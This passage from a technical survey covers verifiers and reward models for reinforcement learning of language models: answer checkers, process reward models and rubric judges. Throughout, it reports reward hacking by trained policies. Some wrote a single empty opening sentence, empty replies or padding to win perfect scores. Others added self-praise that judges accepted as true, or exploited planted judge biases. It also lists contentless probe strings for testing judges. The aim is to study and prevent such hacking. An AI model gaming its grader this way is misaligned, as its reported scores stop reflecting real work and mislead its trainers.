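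General-verifier's result is surprising because its verdicts matched human judgments on 82.7% of the 168 disputed answers and it had helped in all the hybrid runs by Huang and colleagues. Here it apparently worked without a rule-based check first, and it left the policy worse than before training, with AIME accuracy falling from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin a run. A fall that steep looks more like reward hacking than scattered marking errors, but the scores alone don't show which it was.

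Using GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, as a verifier takes a lot of compute, since one pass through Principia with 32 answers per problem means marking about 8 million answers. GPT-OSS-120B also supplied the reference answers, by a vote among eight of its attempts, so an error it makes consistently would also be in the answer key. The gains are still real, since accuracy on AIME, which has its own answer key, rose from 12.5% to 22.7%.

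### Choosing a verifier

The evidence suggests the following procedure for a team that has reference answers.

1. Start with a rule that parses mathematical notation, and mark a sample of its decisions by hand. About 200 rejected and 200 accepted answers from the current policy are enough to estimate each error rate to within seven percentage points.
2. If nearly all the rejected answers are wrong, keep the rule and add nothing. This will often be the case for whole numbers, multiple-choice letters and other short answers. Repeat the check as the policy improves, because recall tends to fall.
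3. If the rule rejects many right answers but accepts hardly any wrong ones, put a model behind it. The best choice on present evidence is a small model that has been trained on right and wrong answers and outputs its verdict directly, like xVerify or TinyV. For mathematics, try leaving the question out of the prompt, but check that real answers still get the right mark, especially if the model learned with the question included.
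4. If the rule also accepts wrong answers, as it can with formulas, let a strong general-purpose model mark every answer. Small fine-tuned verifiers are risky here.
5. Before training, submit answers with no content to any model that will award reward. The published failures give a list to start with: an empty string, a space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, an opening brace, a stretch of gibberish, "Solution", "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the first sentence of a real solution. Try each on about 500 real problems. If none of the 500 passes, the true rate is probably below 0.6%.
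6. Judge the model by the response that passes most often, separately for each dataset. If that rate comes anywhere near the policy's success rate on its hardest problems, fix the prompt or change the model before training.

A verifier that passes the test on the listed answers may still fail on others that the policy produces. An oracle check at every checkpoint, on about 1,000 training problems as in the study by Huang and colleagues, can catch those failures, provided the oracle has passed the same test.

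## Scoring each step of a solution

A checker that compares final answers gives one score for a whole solution. If the policy writes twenty correct steps and makes a mistake in the twenty-first, training makes every token less likely, including those in the correct steps. If the policy reaches the right answer by luck, training reinforces its mistakes. These effects average out over enough samples, because good steps appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, but longer solutions require more samples.

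GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, and such groups are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples $G$ answers, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With eight answers, that is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 92% when $p$ is 1%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned no reward on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. A full pass of training reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

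A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can distinguish between two failed solutions. A step typically ends at a blank line, where the model outputs the probability that the step is correct. The model learns with the same loss as a right-or-wrong classifier, applied once per step. Lambert points out that the step labels mark whether a step is correct, not whether it is on the right path. A policy can exploit this by writing correct steps that don't help solve the problem.

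### Labels from people

The best-known early study is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). Annotators marked each step in the PRM800K dataset as good, neutral or bad. A reward model trained on these labels chose correct solutions to 78% of a representative set of MATH problems, and process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. These results come from choosing among sampled solutions, so they don't show what happens when a policy trains on the scores.

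### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model called the completer. From a given step, the completer finishes the solution $N$ times. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the share of continuations that reach the answer.

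Take a raffle with tickets numbered 1 to 10. Each prime-numbered ticket wins £6, and the hall costs £5. What does the raffle cost altogether? The primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the answer is £29. Suppose the policy writes these four steps and the completer continues from each one eight times:

| Step | Correct? | Continuations reaching £29 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cost is £6 for each prime, plus £5. | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
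| 2. The primes are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which makes four. | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Four prizes cost 4 × £6 = £26. | No | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4. The total is £26 + £5 = £31. | Yes, given step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 includes 1, which isn't prime, and leaves out 2, which is. The two mistakes cancel out, so the step gets perfect hard and soft labels. Step 3 gets a good hard label because two continuations redo the multiplication, and only the soft label indicates a problem. Step 4 adds correctly but gets 0 because the solution is already finished and its answer is wrong. The labels measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer, which is related to the step's correctness but not the same.

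More continuations can make hard labels worse. If one continuation in ten recovers from a wrong step, that step gets a good label 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and almost always with 64. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. On difficult problems, correct steps often get bad labels. If the completer succeeds only one time in twenty from a correct step, all eight continuations fail two-thirds of the time, and the step is labelled bad. Soft labels should reduce both problems, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

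The method needs a lot of computing. The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions using eight continuations per step, which would be about 21 million continuations if each solution had six steps. Reinforcement learning with the step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter policy from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when trained with a learned outcome reward model. But the step-scoring reward model lost its advantage over majority voting as the policy improved. Before training, using it to choose among 256 solutions scored 37.3%, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, it scored 41.1% and the majority vote scored 42.3%.

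Labels from continuations seem poor for locating errors but adequate for choosing answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. A Math-Shepherd model scores 31.5 and a model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, though the two started from different language models. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), the same two models each averaged 60.4% accuracy when choosing among eight solutions.

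Step labels can also come from formal tools. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to label steps for a verifier that reads ordinary prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step with a program instead of a learned model. It argues that using a learned model to judge steps makes the reward gameable again, after rule-based rewards had removed that problem for final answers.

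### Last, minimum or sum

Training usually needs to turn the step scores into a reward, and each way of doing so invites a different kind of cheating. Suppose a reward model scores four answers as follows:

| Answer | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Wrong solution with an error in step 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
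| The same, after restating the question three times | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| A single opening sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding up the step scores rewards padding, so the padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. The last score largely ignores the error in step 3. Using the last score works better when the reward model estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, because that estimate should drop after an error and stay low. The minimum reflects the error, but it discourages any step that might be wrong. Under both the minimum and the last score, the opening sentence alone gets the highest score. Multiplying the scores has the same weakness.

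Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, the four steps get credits of 0.9, 0, −0.8 and −0.2. The first step becomes more likely even though the solution fails. Cheng and colleagues found that this method taught the policy to plan solutions without carrying them out, because planning steps scored well and calculations often didn't. Training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

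Their alternative, PURE, gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. The credits in the example become −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy trained this way reached 49.3% using step scores alone, compared with 48.3% using an answer checker. It also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the checker's accuracy on one benchmark. But these figures come from the best checkpoints. At about training step 270, the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't take into account that no solution follows.

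The researchers then added answer checking for 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training remained stable, and average accuracy across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one competition benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average over the other four rose by only 0.6 points. Two other policies gained 2.0 and 3.0 points on average, so answer checking probably helped, but by less than the 53.3% average suggests.

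### What two reward models failed to notice

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models from Skywork and Qwen. Skywork's estimates the chance of success, so they used its last score. Qwen's looks for the first error, so they used its minimum. They first edited thousands of solutions, or the questions that went with them, and measured how much the scores changed. Some edits kept the meaning and others should have made the solution invalid:

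| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Replace the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored changes of wording but often missed substantive errors. The paper is inconsistent about replaced questions. Its text and plots indicate that Skywork penalises them reliably and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the averages above slightly favour Qwen. The results for inserted assumptions are clearer, though Skywork's small penalty may partly reflect its purpose, since a baseless assumption doesn't always change the final answer. In a further test, an optimiser searched for token strings that would raise the scores of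 flawed solutions. It was far more successful against a small Skywork model than against the two larger models.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using only process rewards. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to just over 0.8, and the policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which received a perfect minimum score because it contains no error.

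To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The style share is therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = 0.43.$$

In the earlier test, rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02, though that test used the larger Skywork model. The drop of 0.169 here therefore suggests that the policy had learned to use wording the reward model favours. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, and the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

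Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The low accuracy is weak evidence for that, because the problems were far too hard for the policy. Even a good reward model has little to reinforce when the policy almost never writes a correct solution. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% means about one correct answer. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the same policy on MATH with an answer checker, it scored zero on the 2024 AIME, and none of their other methods got it above 3.3%.

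The conclusion also fits badly with the Qwen model's scores, which fell by an average of 0.85 when the question's numbers changed. A pure fluency detector would not produce that drop. The PURE runs also showed real improvement on easier problems before hacking began. But a reward model that gives a perfect score to one empty sentence has a serious flaw, whatever the size of the policy. Tiwari and colleagues' runs show that these reward models are unsafe as the only reward, at least on problems the policy can't solve.

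### Different labels, different hacking

Another set of reward models delayed the hacking without human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues give a 14-billion-parameter language model a batch of about 13 solutions with proposed plus or minus marks after the steps. The probability it assigns to those marks indicates how plausible they are. A reward model then learns to predict marks that score well across the batch. For comparison, they also trained a supervised reward model from the same language model on the same solutions, using the human labels.

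They used both reward models to train three policies with PURE's method:

| Policy | Human labels | No human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 steps | No hacking seen in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking seen in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about step 30 | One correct step, then a stop, from about step 100 |

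The unsupervised model also produced good policies. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with it averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% after training with an answer checker. When hacking did occur, the output looked more like a real solution. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, the policy correctly explained that there are two cases and wrote down both equations, then stopped without solving them and still received a reward of 0.99.

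To look for the cause, the researchers trained a third reward model in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The policy stopped giving empty replies but still hacked the reward model, this time by writing a full solution as a single step. This suggests that the kind of hacking depends on the labels rather than the training procedure. Nobody has yet explained why the human labels make empty replies score well.

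The supervised model may have done unusually badly in this comparison. Cheng and colleagues also used PRM800K labels and the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, but hacking took about 270 steps to appear. They had halved the learning rate for runs with process rewards alone, while Gadetsky and colleagues had not. The two studies also found different effects from adding answer checks for 10% of the problems. In the newer study, the checks didn't reliably delay hacking, and hacking came earlier in one run with the supervised model.

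### Keeping the answer checker in charge

VeriGate uses process rewards only where the answer checker provides no signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If every answer fails, each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later ones, and the method compares these sums across the whole group. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with multiplying the step scores and using the product as the only reward:

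| Reward | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker alone | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% |
| Product of step scores alone | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% |
| Product, only when every answer fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | not reported |
| VeriGate without the restriction | 67.7% | 34.0% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% |

Restricting the process reward to failed groups prevented the collapse even with the crude product. VeriGate's own credit scheme adds less. VeriGate beat the checker alone by an average of 3.0 points across six benchmarks for the small policy and 1.6 for the large one. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give a lot of weight to low-scoring benchmarks.

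The collapse didn't occur with the larger policy. That policy may be more robust, but the researchers also trained it differently. They updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept the policy closer to its starting point.

If all step scores lie between 0 and 1, the credit scheme favors early steps regardless of their quality, because the first step of an answer always has the largest sum and the last step the smallest. The restriction to failed groups limits how often this can do harm.

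Even a crude process reward can be better than nothing on problems that the checker can't help with. The researchers trained the small policy only on 2,969 MATH problems where all its earlier attempts had failed. Its GSM8K accuracy was 49.4% after training with the checker, 64.5% with the product of step scores and 68.0% with VeriGate. A second reward model, not used in training, still revealed hacking. Solutions from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 under the training reward model and 0.03 under the second. Solutions from the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies still got more than 98% of these hard problems wrong.

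PRIME, a method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the answer checker to keep the process reward model up to date. It builds on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines an answer's score as the logarithm of how much likelier the answer is under one language model, $\pi_\phi$, than under a fixed reference model. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the score splits into a sum:

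$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale. Training $\pi_\phi$ to score right answers high and wrong answers low therefore also produces a reward for every token, without step labels. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

PRIME keeps training the reward model $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest answers, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, so the model is less likely to become outdated. However, PRIME needs to know whether each answer is right or wrong, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also notes, so it can't replace a missing answer key. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, close to the 48.3% from the checker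 alone, although the two used different training data.

A process reward can also be temporary. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers over 50 updates. A general-purpose language model scored each turn, and programs and a different model scored the finished work. One run gave the process reward a constant weight of 0.5. Another reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30:

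| Reward | Overall score | Score on the longest task | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| With a constant process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| With a fading process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

When the reward's weight stayed constant, the agent learned to inspect more footage and reason at greater length, which the judge scored highly, but it often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Gradually reducing the weight kept much of the careful inspection and let the agent finish more often.

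Most of the benefit came on the longest task, in which the agent added sound and transitions over more than 60 turns. On the three shorter tasks, the average was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 without process reward. The difference may be due to the mix of good and bad turns. When the judge rated the untrained agent on the longest task, 17% of turns were good and 36% were bad, so a single final reward lumped together many turns of both kinds. On the other tasks, good turns far outnumbered bad ones. The researchers chose when to fade the reward after seeing the constant-weight run deteriorate, so other tasks would probably need a different schedule.

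### When step scores are worth using

If a team has an answer key and its policy already solves a fair share of the problems, an answer checker is usually enough. Step scores may speed up learning, but they improve final accuracy only modestly and can cause training to collapse.

Process rewards are more useful when every answer in a group fails, and restricting them to those groups, as VeriGate does, takes little compute. They also seem worthwhile in tasks with dozens of turns, as long as the reward fades before the agent learns to prolong its work. The evidence for fading comes from one agent and one kind of work, so a team should also run a comparison without process rewards.

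When there is no answer key, a process reward model may have to supply the whole reward. Taking the minimum of the step scores is much safer than summing them, but the run should still be short, with frequent checkpoints. Hacking appeared after anything from 30 to several hundred training steps, and sometimes not at all, so no fixed number is safe. Before training, the team should test the reward model with the same contentless answers as for any other judge, plus "Thank you" and a correct first step with nothing after it. If any of these scores as high as a complete solution, the team could try withholding the process reward from responses that don't state a final answer. The policy could still write a wrong answer in a style the reward model scores highly, so someone needs to check a sample of finished solutions.

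## Grading work that has no answer key: rubrics and proofs

Medical advice and mathematical proofs rarely end in a short answer that a verifier can compare with a key. For advice, a language model can check the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. For proofs, a model can learn to look for mistakes as an examiner would. Both methods replace the vague question of how good an answer is with narrower questions that a judge is more likely to get right.

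### From criteria to a score

A criterion's weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge marks a criterion 1 if it describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a reward with

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

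where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ the judge's mark. An answer earns the weight of every good thing it does and every fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight puts the score between 0 and 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. Four of the rubric's seven criteria are enough to show how scoring works. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but never shows the formula.

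| Criterion | Weight | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves out the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, ignoring signs. A scores 5/15, or 0.33, and B scores (5 + 4 + 1)/15, or 0.67. The ranking is right, but A still gets a third of the maximum reward for advice that could harm the patient. In a GRPO group where the other answers score lower, training would reinforce A. An answer that met all four criteria and then made three false claims about the kidneys would score 1, because no criterion covers those claims.

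### Where rubrics have helped

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from reference answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of marking each criterion separately and combining the marks with a formula. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this policy scored up to 31% higher than one trained with a judge that saw only the question and the policy's answer.

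A further experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out for testing, shows where the gain comes from:

| What the judge had to work with | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

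About two-thirds of the improvement came from the reference answer alone, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The model's rubrics worked as well as the physicians', which matters because an expert's rubric can cost hundreds of dollars. But GPT-4o-mini both trained and graded these policies, so the scores may include some reward hacking. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids that problem because it has an answer key. The gain there over the judge without a rubric was smaller, at 7%.

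*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to everyday requests. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality to each request. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions and rated the importance of each. The same model scored each answer 25 times on every item, and the researchers averaged the scores. A program also scored items that could be checked exactly, such as how often a letter appears. The researchers used the totals to choose the better answer in each pair and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the pairs with DPO.

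| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The checklist was the only source of preferences that improved all five benchmarks in the study. The most informative comparison is between the same judge with and without the checklist, where adding the checklist turned a small loss into a gain. The paper's title is too sweeping, though, since the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

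With DPO, the policy learned from a fixed set of answers, so it also had little opportunity to exploit the judge. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. In response, the researchers added one requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. The answer had to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

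### Judges that misread the rubric

A policy in reinforcement learning has far more chances to find a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how often the policy benefits from those mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but was not used in training. On the policy's answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

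A rising training score can come from better answers or from more judging errors. To separate them, the researchers looked at what had changed every 25 steps. They listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

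If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Field | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers, but when the weak judge graded them in medicine, their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

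Part of the rise could come from real improvements becoming scarcer as training goes on. If the judge gives 40 wrong credits in every interval while the number of right ones falls from 60 to 20, the share of credits that are wrong climbs from 40% to 67%. The judge gives wrong credit no more often than before.

HealthBench scores provide separate evidence of a decline. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its own scores don't support that) and still finished well above its starting point. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

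The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 marks in each field, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. Because the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

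A language model described why each of 53,447 wrong credits occurred, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three main kinds of error. On the bicarbonate question, they might look like this:

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | A criterion asks for the formula and the result. The answer gives only the formula. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq without explaining the small dose. The judge credits an explanation anyway. |
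| Accepting something related | 29.4% | A criterion asks for the risks of overcorrection. The answer describes the risks of acidosis itself. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same. The grading instructions already told both judges to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met. Splitting a compound criterion into separate items would probably help more than repeating that instruction.

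### A stopping signal without a judge

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which compares what the policy writes unaided with what it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt, $\ell_{\text{with}}$.
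3. Calculate the same average for the same answers without the rubric, $\ell_{\text{without}}$.
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\,(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}).$$

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it.

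That is useful because the rubric-guided answers were much better by the panel's standard. In the medical run with the weak judge, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while unaided answers never exceeded 0.38. Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop training.

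The quality benefit was small. Across three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the weak judge's score peaked. But stopping early also saves compute, and checking the gap requires no outside model.

The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how closely the policy's answers resemble those the policy would write to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

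### Rubrics that leave things out

Mahmoud and colleagues found those problems by having the three panel models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When the models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges were the same, so misreading the rubric can't be the main explanation. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

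| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a recommendation to see a doctor, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than anticipating everything that could be wrong with it. During training, the share of wanted content that answers included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while success at avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of false claims grew.

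The 78.4% probably overstates how much worse the answers became. The instructions for judging without a rubric made conciseness one of five qualities to rate, and told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew less, the same comparison was much closer. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a clear winner, the judges preferred the untrained policy on 57%, and its average overall rating was only 0.24 points higher.

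A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, one panel member's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These results also make the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret, since a policy can score higher on a rubric while its answers get worse overall.

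Adding criteria that penalize faults could help, but writing good ones may take human effort. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all such criteria from their model-written rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The general requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist may be a better starting point, because it rules out padding without anyone having to anticipate specific errors.

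### Answers that praise themselves

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a rubric for each prompt. In early experiments, the policy added statements that it had followed every instruction, and the judge accepted these claims as true. In one example, a teacher asked for five jokes about numbers. The policy added notes explaining how the jokes met the requirements, then revised and repeated the whole set until the answer broke off.

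He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. With these criteria, the policy answered the teacher with five jokes and nothing else. The researchers say that this solved the problem, but they only compare sample answers and do not report how often self-praise occurred.

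The reward rule probably helped. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so it lost the whole reward if the judge noticed self-praise. Under an average of ten equally weighted criteria, it would lose only a tenth, and self-praise would still raise the reward if it gained false credit on two other criteria. The all-or-nothing rule also produced a better policy, which met every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met and 51.4% before training. However, the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, so the comparison favours that rule.

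He and colleagues also trained the judge on human experts' marks, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728. With the untrained judge, a policy that was asked to write a birthday invitation with five exclamation points counted them in its answer and rewrote the invitation repeatedly.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses or exactly when a policy starts exploiting them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known weaknesses to the scoring. One judge scored the answer against its rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following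 tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), rewarding one such feature per run. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. It never exploited blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the format in medical answers, probably because those features are rare there.

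| Task and bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Auditing agent's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

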